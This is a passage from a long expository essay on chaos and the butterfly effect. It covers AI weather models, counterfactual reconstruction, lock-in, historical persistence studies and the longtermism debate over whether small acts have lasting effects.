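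Tests like these can detect only fairly large changes in the odds. An event with a true probability of 50% may easily occur in as few as 10 or as many as 20 of 30 runs, so a shift of several points would go unnoticed. Yasuda and Kido (2026), in *Quantifying internal variability in large-ensemble climate data with the Wasserstein distance*, compared whole distributions in a 40-run version of the same ensemble. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. In tests on artificial data with outliers, their method needed about 40 runs to give stable results. For the van's injury figures, the distance is £1, which equals the actual difference in expected harm, whereas total variation gave only a limit of £100.

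No practical ensemble could detect a one-in-a-million change in the probability of a disaster, so the belief that tiny disturbances leave such probabilities almost unchanged rests mainly on the theory of mixing. The runs also began with essentially the same ocean state, and Kay and colleagues note that the deep ocean's memory can last several thousand years. A change to the ocean's starting state might shift the odds for far longer than a change to the air.

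### A single nudge and a lasting push

Even in a system that forgets, a disturbance can shift the odds permanently if it never stops. Suppose the weather chain has settled down, so that 40% of days are calm, and something raises the chance of a storm after a calm day from 0.30 to 0.31. If this lasts for one day, the next day's chance of a storm rises by 0.4 percentage points, and the effect then halves daily. If it lasts for ever, each day adds another 0.4 points while the earlier contributions fade:

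0.4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 0.8 points

The exact answer is 0.78 points, because the sum ignores the way each day's push slightly alters the effect of the next.

*Linear response theory* extends this calculation to much more complicated systems. It treats a weak, lasting push as a series of momentary nudges and adds up their fading effects to find how far the push shifts the system's long-run average. Lucarini and colleagues measured the effect of one nudge in their noisy version of Lorenz's model. From each of a million starting states, they ran the model twice, with nudges in opposite directions, and averaged the differences between the paired runs. The average difference oscillated and died away.

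Lembo, Lucarini and Ragone (2019), in *Beyond Forcing Scenarios*, applied the theory to a full climate model. They doubled carbon dioxide all at once in one set of runs and used the results to work out the effect of a momentary nudge. From this they predicted how the average global temperature would change if carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year until it doubled, and their prediction closely matched a second set of runs. The doubling eventually warmed the model by about 3.5 degrees. The effect of a momentary nudge faded, but very slowly after the first hundred years, because the ocean takes a long time to adjust.

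One late departure is a brief nudge, but a scheduling program that sends every van out two minutes late every day could change the odds of a crash for as long as the firm uses it. A single act can also have a lasting effect if it leaves something behind, as burning fuel leaves carbon dioxide in the air.

Linear response theory describes averages over many runs, so it cannot predict a single history. According to *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019), the mathematician David Ruelle's version applies to an idealised class of chaotic systems, and extending it to the climate relies on a hypothesis about how large chaotic systems behave. The theory can also fail near a tipping point, where, as Lucarini notes, even an infinitesimal push may have a large effect.

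### Which information survives chaos?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that simple descriptions of the world work because most systems lose nearly all information about their earlier states. He gives the example of billiard balls on a frictionless table, whose positions soon become unpredictable as they collide, like those of Borel's molecules. But the collisions never change the total energy, the number of balls or the size of the table, so forecasts of those quantities stay as accurate as they were at the start. For a simple gas, the corresponding quantities are energy, number of molecules and volume, which are enough to calculate its temperature and pressure.

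Wentworth concludes that chaos usually destroys all the information relevant to the distant future except a small summary. By "destroys" he means that the information becomes useless in practice. In a deterministic system it still exists, as it did with the two coins, but is scattered among details too fine to measure. If he is right, the van's delay can change the odds of large-scale events in the distant future only by changing the summary.

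This is standard physics for a sealed box of gas, but it is much less certain for a society, and Wentworth grants that the size of the summary is an empirical question. If the summary of human affairs contains millions of quantities, a small act could make a lasting difference in millions of ways. Readers of his argument have pointed out that, unlike anything in a gas, cells copy genes, which preserves details that random noise would otherwise erase, and people lock their doors to protect what they want to keep.

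### The piranha theorem

Even before a system forgets, there is a limit on how many separate causes can have large, predictable effects on the same outcome. Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2022), in *The piranha problem*, collect several versions of this result, which they name after the saying that a tank with many piranhas will soon have far fewer. In the simplest version, the causes X₁ to Xₚ are uncorrelated with one another, and their correlations with an outcome y satisfy

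corr(X₁, y)² + corr(X₂, y)² + ... + corr(Xₚ, y)² ≤ 1

The square of the correlation between a cause and an outcome is the share of the outcome's variation that a straight-line relationship with the cause accounts for. If several causes are uncorrelated with each other, their shares add up to at most 100%. A cause with a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1%, so an outcome can have at most 100 uncorrelated causes of that strength.

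Tosh and colleagues were writing about claims in psychology and political science that football results, shark attacks and many other incidental events have large effects on how people vote. They argue that such claims go beyond the butterfly effect because they require small causes to have effects that are predictable as well as large. They imagine 100 unnoticed stimuli that each change a person's walking speed by 13%. If the stimuli acted independently, chance combinations of them would often nearly double or halve it, which is absurd.

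The same limit applies to vans. If the departure times of a million vans vary independently and all correlate equally strongly with next month's rainfall, none of those correlations can exceed 0.001. A version of the theorem based on information covers nonlinear relationships too. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit of information, so at most 100 independent causes can each provide a hundredth of a bit about it.

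However, a cause can be decisive without being correlated with the outcome. If two fair coins are tossed, turning over either one always changes whether they match, but seeing only one doesn't help you guess whether they do. Similarly, each of the million vans could determine whether it rains on a particular day, if the direction of its effect depended on what all the others did. The theorem therefore does not limit pathwise differences.

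The limit is also looser when the causes are correlated. If one program chooses all million departure times, the vans may act as a single cause with a large effect on the outcome.

The theorem also doesn't rule out tiny increases in the probability of a catastrophe, which can still mean significant expected harm. If a coin toss decides whether that probability is one or two in a billion, the correlation between the toss and the catastrophe is only about 0.00001. The inequality would allow billions of independent causes with correlations that small.

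Neither the theorem nor Wentworth's argument rules out a lasting change in the odds from one particular output. The theorem limits how many strong, independent causes there can be, but it doesn't exclude any given one. Under Wentworth's argument, an effect can last if it changes a quantity that chaos does not erase.

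## Can a world model leave out small scales and still predict well?

Every world model leaves something out, and a weather model leaves out nearly everything, including molecules, gusts, small clouds and moving vehicles. Weather forecasting is a good place to measure how such omissions affect accuracy, because forecasters can check their predictions within days. AI weather models are the clearest case, since most use a neural network that learns from about 40 years of records how the atmosphere changes over a period of hours, without equations for fluid flow. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own prediction as the next starting point. The usual training data is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that describes the air at points about 30 kilometres apart.

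Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models forecast better than the best physics-based ones by many common measures. But their grid is too coarse to represent the van. Departures at 9:00 and 9:02 give the same starting state, so the two forecasts are identical and the predicted pathwise difference is zero forever. If Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, that prediction is badly wrong, though the error doesn't make next week's forecast worse.

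### Disturbances large enough to register

A fairer test uses a disturbance that is tiny but still large enough for the model to represent. The experiment Palmer describes was such a test. Selz and Craig ran it on the AI model Pangu-Weather, which failed, and reported the result in *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). Their follow-up, *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), covered six AI models of very different designs.

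The researchers took five estimates of the world's weather on 26 June 2021, which differed by about as much as the real uncertainty in the observations, and shrank the differences 1,000-fold. They then ran the AI models from these starting points and, for comparison, did the same with ICON, a physics-based model. In ICON's most detailed version, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mainly around rain and storms. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way.

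| Model | Early growth of tiny differences | Implied limit on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Fast, around rain and storms | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | No fast growth | None |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, on ordinary processors | No fast growth | None |
| GraphCast, on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 15 days |
| GraphCast on ordinary processors, NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
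| FourCastNet and GenCast, on graphics processors | Slightly faster, from numerical noise | Unclear |

The numerical noise probably came from the graphics processors that usually run these models. These processors use less precise numbers, and their rounding errors can be larger than the disturbance being tested. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors instead, the fast growth disappeared. It would have remained if it came from anything the models had learned about the weather.

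All the AI models are still chaotic. After about two days, the differences grew at a similar rate in every model, with their energy doubling roughly once a day. In the models without fast early growth, that rate stayed the same however small the differences were, so each thousandfold cut in their starting energy would add about ten days to the forecast, with no limit to the total. Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 behaves the same way. ICON behaved more like the fluid in his 1969 paper, where better measurements bring smaller and smaller gains.

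ICON is only a model too, but its fast growth begins in storms, where there is a known physical mechanism for it. By contrast, the AI models' results differed from one model to another and were sometimes inconsistent within a single model.

### Why leaving variables out can help

Selz and Craig think the AI models failed because of errors in their training records. Those errors are about 1,000 times larger than the disturbances in the test, so the records can't show what such small disturbances do. Low resolution alone does not seem to explain the failure, because ICON still showed the effect on an 80-kilometre grid.

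Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation with training data that contained no measurement errors. They used the same toy atmosphere as Kühbacher and colleagues, which has eight slow large-scale variables and 256 fast small-scale ones. They trained some networks on only the slow variables and others of the same design on all 264. They also varied the time between successive states.

The networks trained on only the slow variables showed no butterfly effect, even though their data were exact. They also forecast better. With the coarsest data, the error in the slow variables was about a seventh of that for a network trained on every variable at the shortest time step. Only networks trained on complete or nearly complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny disturbances.

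The Lyapunov exponents help to explain why. Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured how fast a tiny disturbance grows in the slow variables:

| System | Exponent (per time unit) | Doubling time, if one unit is five days |
|---|---|---|
| True system | 21.9 | 4 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, shortest step | 26.8 | 3 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables only, longest step | 2.81 | 30 hours |

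Leaving out the fast variables made the exponent about eight times smaller, though the estimates are rough because they varied a good deal between starting states. A network that tracks the fast variables gets them slightly wrong at every step, and these errors double within hours and spread to the slow variables. A network that leaves out the fast variables avoids these errors and learns only their average effect on the slow ones.

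Leaving variables out helps when the forecaster would get them wrong anyway. Anyone with the exact equations and the exact starting state would do best to use every variable. Omission may also have helped partly by making the learning task easier. After a single step, before errors had time to grow, the networks with all 264 variables were already six to seven times less accurate on the slow variables.

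Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. They counted a forecast as skilful while its pattern of departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real pattern. The skilful range fell from 9.3 days for the 24-hour version to 2.0 days for the 1-hour version. Tiny disturbances grew faster in the versions with shorter steps, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones, much as they do in ICON.

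The drop may have other causes. A nine-day forecast takes 9 steps in the 24-hour version and 216 in the 1-hour version, which gives errors more chances to build up. The 1-hour version also produced unphysical weather near the poles and too much variation at the smallest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call its behaviour "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real effect. The toy atmosphere is stronger evidence, because there they could compare networks that had the same time step but different variables.

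They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 reconstructed past weather skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. This should be practically impossible, because friction smooths out small motions, and reversing the equations makes the smallest errors grow extremely fast. In the toy atmosphere, the ability vanished once the training data included all the variables. The coarse data had left out much of the friction along with the small scales. A model can therefore forecast well even if it misses the friction that makes the real atmosphere practically irreversible.

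### Forecasts beyond 30 days

Perhaps the AI models are accurate here, and small scales matter less to large-scale weather than Lorenz thought. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for starting states from which GraphCast could forecast real weather more than two weeks ahead. They compared each forecast with the real outcome and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

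Adjusting the starting state reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86% across 732 starting times in 2020, and the error fell in every case. For a smaller set of 61, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that no starting state should allow such long forecasts if small-scale errors ruin every forecast within two weeks. They suggest that rapid error growth at small scales may affect the large scales only weakly.

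The method needs hindsight, so it cannot yet improve a real forecast. The results show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a well-chosen starting state, but they don't show that two almost identical atmospheres would stay alike for that long. The adjustments may correct faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. GraphCast also lacks realistic growth of small-scale errors, so its large-scale weather may be easier to control from the starting state than the real atmosphere's.

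In the van example, the dispute affects only how soon the two-minute delay changes the large-scale weather. If that weather is predictable for 30 days instead of 14, the change may take some weeks longer.

### Replacing the missing scales with noise

A model that omits small scales can make up for some of the loss by adding randomness in their place. An invented example shows what this restores. Let x be how far the wind at a weather station is above or below its average, in metres per second. Each day, half of x remains, and small eddies add or subtract 1, depending on details too fine to record:

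tomorrow's x = x/2 + 1 or x/2 − 1

If both signs are equally likely, x is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2 after a few weeks, so the wind is more than 1 metre per second above average on a quarter of days.

A model without the eddies could use their average effect, which is zero. In that model x shrinks towards zero, and so does the chance of a day more than 1 metre per second above average. A model that tosses a fair coin each day to choose the sign of their effect gives the correct chance of such a day, 25%, but it doesn't predict which days those will be. One run of the coin-tossing model is also a worse single forecast than always predicting the average wind, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.63 metres per second compared with 1.15. Forecasters can get the benefits of both by making many noisy runs, then using the average as the best guess and the spread to estimate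 the odds.

Suppose the van's delay changes the eddies' contribution on one day from +1 to −1. The effect on the odds fades over time, as it did in the two-state weather chain. But the model cannot give the true pathwise difference between the 9:00 and 9:02 runs, whether they share their later coin tosses or each have their own. That difference depends on how the delay changes all the later eddies, which the model leaves out.

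Coin tosses are too simple a model for most real systems. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a result from statistical physics that describes how the slow variables of a deterministic system behave when the fast ones are removed. The slow variables act as if they were subject to random disturbances, but they also have memory, so their next state depends on their past as well as their present. Adding independent noise at each step reproduces the randomness but not the memory.

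The kind of noise also matters in practice. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 forecasts from each of four AI weather models that have built-in randomness against 50 from the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For patterns thousands of kilometres across, GenCast's forecasts had a realistic spread from the start, and those of the other three models reached one within about 12 hours.

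The models were less realistic at small scales. In NeuralGCM's random version, the spread in patterns about 400 kilometres across started at less than a tenth of the correct size and did not grow properly. The other three models started with nearly the full spread at that scale, so the test could not show whether they would reproduce the rapid growth of a tiny disturbance. Two of them, GenCast and AIFS-ENS, draw their noise independently at each grid point, and both built up too much energy at small scales. FourCastNet 3, whose noise is correlated between neighbouring places, did somewhat better.

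Selz and Craig suggest training a random model on the butterfly effect directly, using many physics-based runs that start almost identically. The model could then reproduce how far such runs spread apart, but only for one size of starting disturbance, and they expect it to be of little use for ordinary forecasting.

Even noise that gives the right odds under past conditions may give the wrong ones when conditions change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite research in which simplified models with missing variables failed to predict how a system responds to an outside push. They also ask whether missing small scales partly explain why AI models struggle with extreme weather unlike anything in their records. A model could therefore predict ordinary days well and still misjudge the rare disasters that matter most for safety.

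### What would have happened instead?

Including every variable would not be enough to recover the path history would have taken under the baseline. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard method for reconstructing such paths. For the van, the method would use records of the morning to infer the chance events that affected the traffic, then replay the morning with the same chance events but a 9:00 departure.

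Aalaila and colleagues applied the method to a model of a population that grows until it levels off and to two chaotic systems with three variables each, Lorenz's 1963 model and the Rössler system. They knew the form of the equations exactly but had only noisy observations of each system. In the chaotic systems, they changed one starting value by 0.0001 and compared the method's alternative histories with the path the true equations gave from the changed start.

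| Numbers used for the constants in Lorenz's equations | Steps before the histories clearly separated |
|---|---|
| True values | About 500 |
| Best estimates from the observations | About 300 |
| Random draws from the range the observations allowed | About 10 |

The method accurately reconstructed what had happened, even when its alternative histories were badly wrong. The alternative histories for the population were far less sensitive to error. When Aalaila and colleagues doubled the population's starting size from 10 to 20, they stayed close to the correct path, because the population levels off at the same size from either start.

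The comparison probably makes the method look somewhat worse than it is. The alternative histories included random disturbances and the path treated as correct did not, so some of the separation may come from that noise. But uncertainty about the constants made the histories separate much sooner, and anyone modeling a real system has to estimate those constants from data.

A traffic model could therefore reproduce every red light and missed train of the actual morning and still be wrong about what would have happened after a 9:00 departure. The odds it gives are easier to check, because the firm can compare them with what happened on hundreds of other mornings.

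## When do small effects last instead of fading?

In the two-state weather chain, the effect of the van's delay on the odds faded because every calm or stormy spell eventually ended. Some conditions, such as extinction, never end. If a system can enter a state that it cannot leave, a small early disturbance may change the odds permanently.

### A chain with two permanent endings

Suppose a society is in one of two conditions, A or B. Each year, it has a 1% chance of settling permanently into a good state if it is in A, or into a bad state if it is in B. Otherwise, it is equally likely to be in A or B the next year. Entering a state that then persists for a very long time is called *lock-in*.

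Once the society reaches a coin toss, the two endings are equally likely. The chance that it eventually reaches the good one is therefore

starting in A: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

starting in B: 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

| Years elapsed | Chance of good lock-in by then, starting in A | Starting in B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3% | 4.3% | 1 |
| 100 | 32.2% | 31.2% | 1 |
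| 1,000 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 |

The gap never closes. It comes entirely from societies that locked in during the first year and so never tossed the coin. Someone who looked only at societies still moving between A and B would miss it and conclude that the starting point stopped mattering after one toss.

If A and B last longer, the permanent gap is wider. Suppose half of any difference between them survives each year, as in the weather chain. The starting condition then has several years to influence the ending, and the gap is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), or 2 points. If nine-tenths of the difference survives each year, the gap is 9 points. An effect that fades slowly is more likely to still be present when something permanent happens.

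A disturbance can permanently change the odds of each ending only if the chance of reaching that ending depends on something the disturbance alters. Lock-in alone is not enough. If states A and B each carried a 0.5% chance of the good ending and a 0.5% chance of the bad one, the odds would be even from either start. Two independent histories would still finish in opposite states half the time, so the pathwise difference could be permanent even though the distributional difference was zero.

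### The Pólya urn

Effects can also last without a sudden, irreversible step. The standard example is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. Each red draw makes the next one more likely to be red. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

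After a red first draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue. The expected share of red then stays at two-thirds however many draws follow, because the probability that the next ball added is red equals the current share of red. After a blue first draw, the expected share stays at one-third. Red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority if the first draw is red and a 25% chance if it is blue.

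Later interventions have much smaller effects, but these effects do not fade. Adding one extra red ball to an urn with 1,000 of each colour raises red's chance of a final majority from 50% to 50.9%. With a million of each, the chance rises to only 50.03%.

### Songs and river towns

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, 2006) reports an online experiment, the Music Lab, that tested whether a cultural market behaves like this. The 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what others had done. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

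Different songs won in different worlds. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the download counts. Quality still mattered, because the independent group's favourites rarely did badly and its least popular songs rarely did well. In a Pólya urn, no colour has an advantage like this, so the model exaggerates how much early luck can affect the outcome.

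The experiment shows that chance early choices can produce different winners, but it ran for only weeks. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin, 2012) gives evidence over a longer period, from American towns at places where rivers drop from the uplands to the coastal plain. Boats could not pass the falls, so traders unloaded there and carried their goods overland. Towns such as Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, grew up to serve them. Railways and canals made this work obsolete long ago, yet Bleakley and Lin found that people still cluster at these sites more than at other places along the same rivers.

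### Bombed cities

Much larger shocks have sometimes had little lasting effect. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) examined 303 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. American bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities and killed about 300,000 people, while roughly 80% of the cities in the study were nearly untouched. The bombed cities caught up, in less than 20 years according to Yamada and Yamada (2021). If growth worked like a Pólya urn, they should have remained smaller relative to the others. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city typically also recovered its former share of manufacturing.

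On 9 August 1945, cloud hid Kokura from an American crew carrying an atomic bomb, so they dropped it on Nagasaki. More than 25,000 people there died or went missing. For them and for everyone who might have descended from them, the difference was permanent. But Nagasaki had regained its pre-war population by the mid-1950s, as Thorstad notes in *The scope of longtermism*. An effect can therefore disappear from a coarse measure, such as a city's population, and still make an enormous difference to who lived and died.

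Vietnam shows a similar recovery. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts. Because the American military could have chosen to bomb districts that were already poor or already growing, they used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South, to isolate differences in bombing that had little to do with a district's prospects. They found no robust harm to consumption, literacy, infrastructure or population density by 2002, and no robust increase in poverty.

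Both studies compare places within one country, so they would miss damage that held the whole country back. Places also do not always recover. *Apocalypse Laos* (JPRI, 2021) attributes part of Laos's continuing poverty to the lasting effects of war.

Established patterns of settlement survived in both the bombed cities and the river towns, in Japan after the destruction of buildings and in America after the loss of the original reason to live there. A trading post founded beside a waterfall in the 1700s resembles an early draw from the urn. The sites of the bombed cities already had harbours, roads, landowners and former residents who wanted to return. Davis and Weinstein attribute much of this persistence to geography. Japan's regional population densities in 1600 have a correlation of 0.76 with those in 1998.

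Statistical studies of persistence also have a common weakness, which Morgan Kelly described in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so 500 districts may provide no more independent evidence than 50. A test that treats them all as independent will make chance patterns look like strong effects. Kelly replaced the historical causes in published studies with random noise that gave nearby places similar values. In many cases the noise explained modern differences at least as well as the supposed cause had. This is a reason to doubt many reports of lasting effects, though not the Music Lab's, because it assigned people to worlds at random. Studies that find no effect also call for caution, because if the true uncertainty is larger than reported, they could have missed a moderate effect.

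### The washing-out hypothesis

Philosophers have debated the same question about much longer timescales. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's decisions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider an objection they call the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected-value difference between two actions shrinks so quickly over time that their near-term effects usually matter more. They accept this for some decisions but reject it for society's decisions about how to spend its resources, because some actions change the odds of entering one long-lasting state instead of another.

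Greaves and MacAskill's conditions match the chain with two permanent endings. There must be at least two lasting states that differ in value. The world must not be in any of them yet, and some available action must change which one it is likely to enter. Their clearest example is the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. They estimate that every $100 spent on a NASA survey reduced the probability of human extinction by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If 10¹⁴ people would otherwise live in the future, that saves 0.05 lives on average, twice as many as $100 spent on mosquito nets.

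This calculation depends on how long the benefit lasts. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models the events that could end it. Suppose spending on safety prevents a catastrophe that would have destroyed civilisation. The benefit ends if another catastrophe destroys it later anyway. It also ends if a new civilisation would by then have replaced the lost one. Tarsney assumes that such nullifying events occur at a constant rate r per year, so the probability that the original difference still matters after t years is

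e^(−rt)

and the difference lasts 1/r years on average.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending on safety would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately pessimistic figure. If civilisation stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the expected gain from safety spending is

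2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ = 0.00012 years of healthy life per year

At that rate, the difference has to last about 83 million years to match public health, so the rate of nullifying events must be below about 0.000000012 a year, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. If civilisation spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the amount at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. The threshold then rises to 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

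Nobody knows the true rate at which effects are wiped out, and this uncertainty makes lasting effects more likely than the average rate would suggest. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. An effect then has a 45% chance of lasting a thousand years, because most effects survive that long at the lower rate. Using the average rate of about 0.5% would wrongly put the chance at 0.6%. Tarsney finds that even small probabilities of space settlement and of a very low rate are enough to make safety spending better than public health spending. If each of those probabilities is one in a thousand, safety spending has at least 47 times the expected value. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and some philosophers doubt that such probabilities should decide what people do.

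### Do many present choices escape fading?

Thorstad argues that few small effects last. He expects the probability of a long-term effect to fall much faster than its size grows. For example, if an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than 50 is below one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is negligible. His main evidence is that historians and economists have struggled to find lasting effects even of events as destructive as the bombing of Japan and Vietnam. He mentions possible exceptions, including lower trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade. But he points out that such findings are rare and often disputed, and that the immediate harm was usually comparable in importance to the lasting effects.

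The historical record is good evidence that most effects fade over decades, but much weaker evidence about rare lock-ins. If a society had a one-in-10,000 chance of lock-in each year, a historian who followed it for 50 years would have a 99.5% chance of seeing none. Thorstad accepts that the asteroid survey may be an exception, since extinction is permanent and astronomers can predict impacts unusually well. He is more doubtful about efforts to reduce risks from AI or engineered diseases, because those risks are harder to forecast and the efforts may backfire.

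### Could AI make more things permanent?

William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that past instability is a poor guide to the future, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have failed to make their wishes permanent because they die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their goals. MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, could remove all three obstacles.

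His main example is a country or alliance that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, gives it control over robot police and soldiers, and stores copies of it in many places so that no single disaster can destroy it. It checks later versions against the original as they learn and change. Other routes to lock-in include rulers who copy their own minds, citizens designed to share the regime's values, and star systems that are much easier to defend than to conquer.

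A government would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk falls. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and that chance halves in every later period, it has an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% per period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually.

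MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, and it depends on someone managing to give an AGI a goal that stays fixed for centuries, with no rival or accident interfering. But the argument holds even if none of this is certain, because in the chain even a 1% annual chance of lock-in was enough to keep the gap from closing.

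### What an ordinary output would need

Most of MacAskill's examples involve governments and other powerful groups. For a single ordinary output to matter in this way, its effect would have to reach whatever determines the outcome before the outcome is settled. An effect can also last without mattering. Tarsney gives the example of burying a rustproof object deep underground, which may make a difference for a million years without making anything better or worse.

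High stakes could make up for a very small effect. Suppose an output raises the chance that society is in A instead of B by one in a trillion. With a 1% chance of lock-in that year, the chance of the good ending rises by 10⁻¹⁴. If the good ending is better than the bad one by the value of 10¹⁴ lives, the expected gain is one life. With a one-in-a-million chance of lock-in, the expected gain is a ten-thousandth of a life. If the output instead makes B more likely by the same amount, these expected gains become losses.

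In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney consider whether reasoning like this extends to everyday choices, but reach no firm conclusion. One argument that it does is that the far future depends on many present variables, and even a mundane choice probably affects at least one of them. Thorstad replies that such influence usually fades, or that its possible good and bad effects largely cancel. He adds that the argument from enormous stakes works only if the stakes are astronomical. If reducing the risk of catastrophe is only a few orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, it need not dominate a choice of breakfast cereal.

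Delaying the van by two minutes may well change who is born and who later governs, but nobody has a reason to think that leaving at 9:02 favours A over B. An AI system is more likely to shift the odds in a particular direction when its output bears directly on a possible lock-in, for example when it drafts part of a constitution that an AGI will enforce or helps choose the AGI's goals.

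## Do the effects nobody can foresee cancel out?

The van's delay almost certainly makes the distant future better or worse, perhaps by a great deal, but nobody can tell which. Philosophers call this *simple cluelessness*, where we don't know the remote effects of our options and no evidence favours either one. They disagree about whether it should trouble anyone.

### Lenman's objection

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit raiding a village in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. The bandit spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its results, sparing her looks catastrophic. But even that is uncertain, because one of Hitler's victims might have had a descendant who was worse still.

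MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. Many acts affect who is born, so their consequences include everything those people and their descendants do. The consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. If an act is right only when its actual consequences are best, hardly anyone can tell which acts are right. A consequentialist could not even tell whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust, since that also changed who was born. Starting it was plainly wrong, so on this argument consequentialism must be false.

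A consequentialist might answer that the bandit did not cause the Holocaust, because other people's free choices came in between. According to the MIT notes, this is probably not in the spirit of the theory, since the case for famine relief seems equally strong whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine. Giving up consequentialism would not remove the difficulty either, because, as Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

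### Ripples on a pond

Earlier philosophers hoped that remote effects would be too small to matter. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's effects become trifling over time, because later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act a person chooses. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

Greaves rejects this with the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across a road. Like the van's late departure, the delay changes which children other people conceive. The difference between what one child does in a lifetime and what another would have done usually matters far more than the help. The number of people affected also tends to grow with each generation.

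If that is right, Moore and Smart were wrong about the pathwise difference, though the expected-value difference could still fade.

### A million effects of size one

Perhaps the remote effects are large but cancel out, with as many good ones as bad. Suppose an act has n later effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit, independently of the others. Their sum is a *random walk*, like the position of someone who tosses a coin before every step to decide whether to go left or right. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is

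typical net effect = √n

Now suppose the act also has a known benefit of 10 units.

| Later effects | Typical net effect | Net effect as a share of n | Chance that they outweigh the known benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 49.6% |

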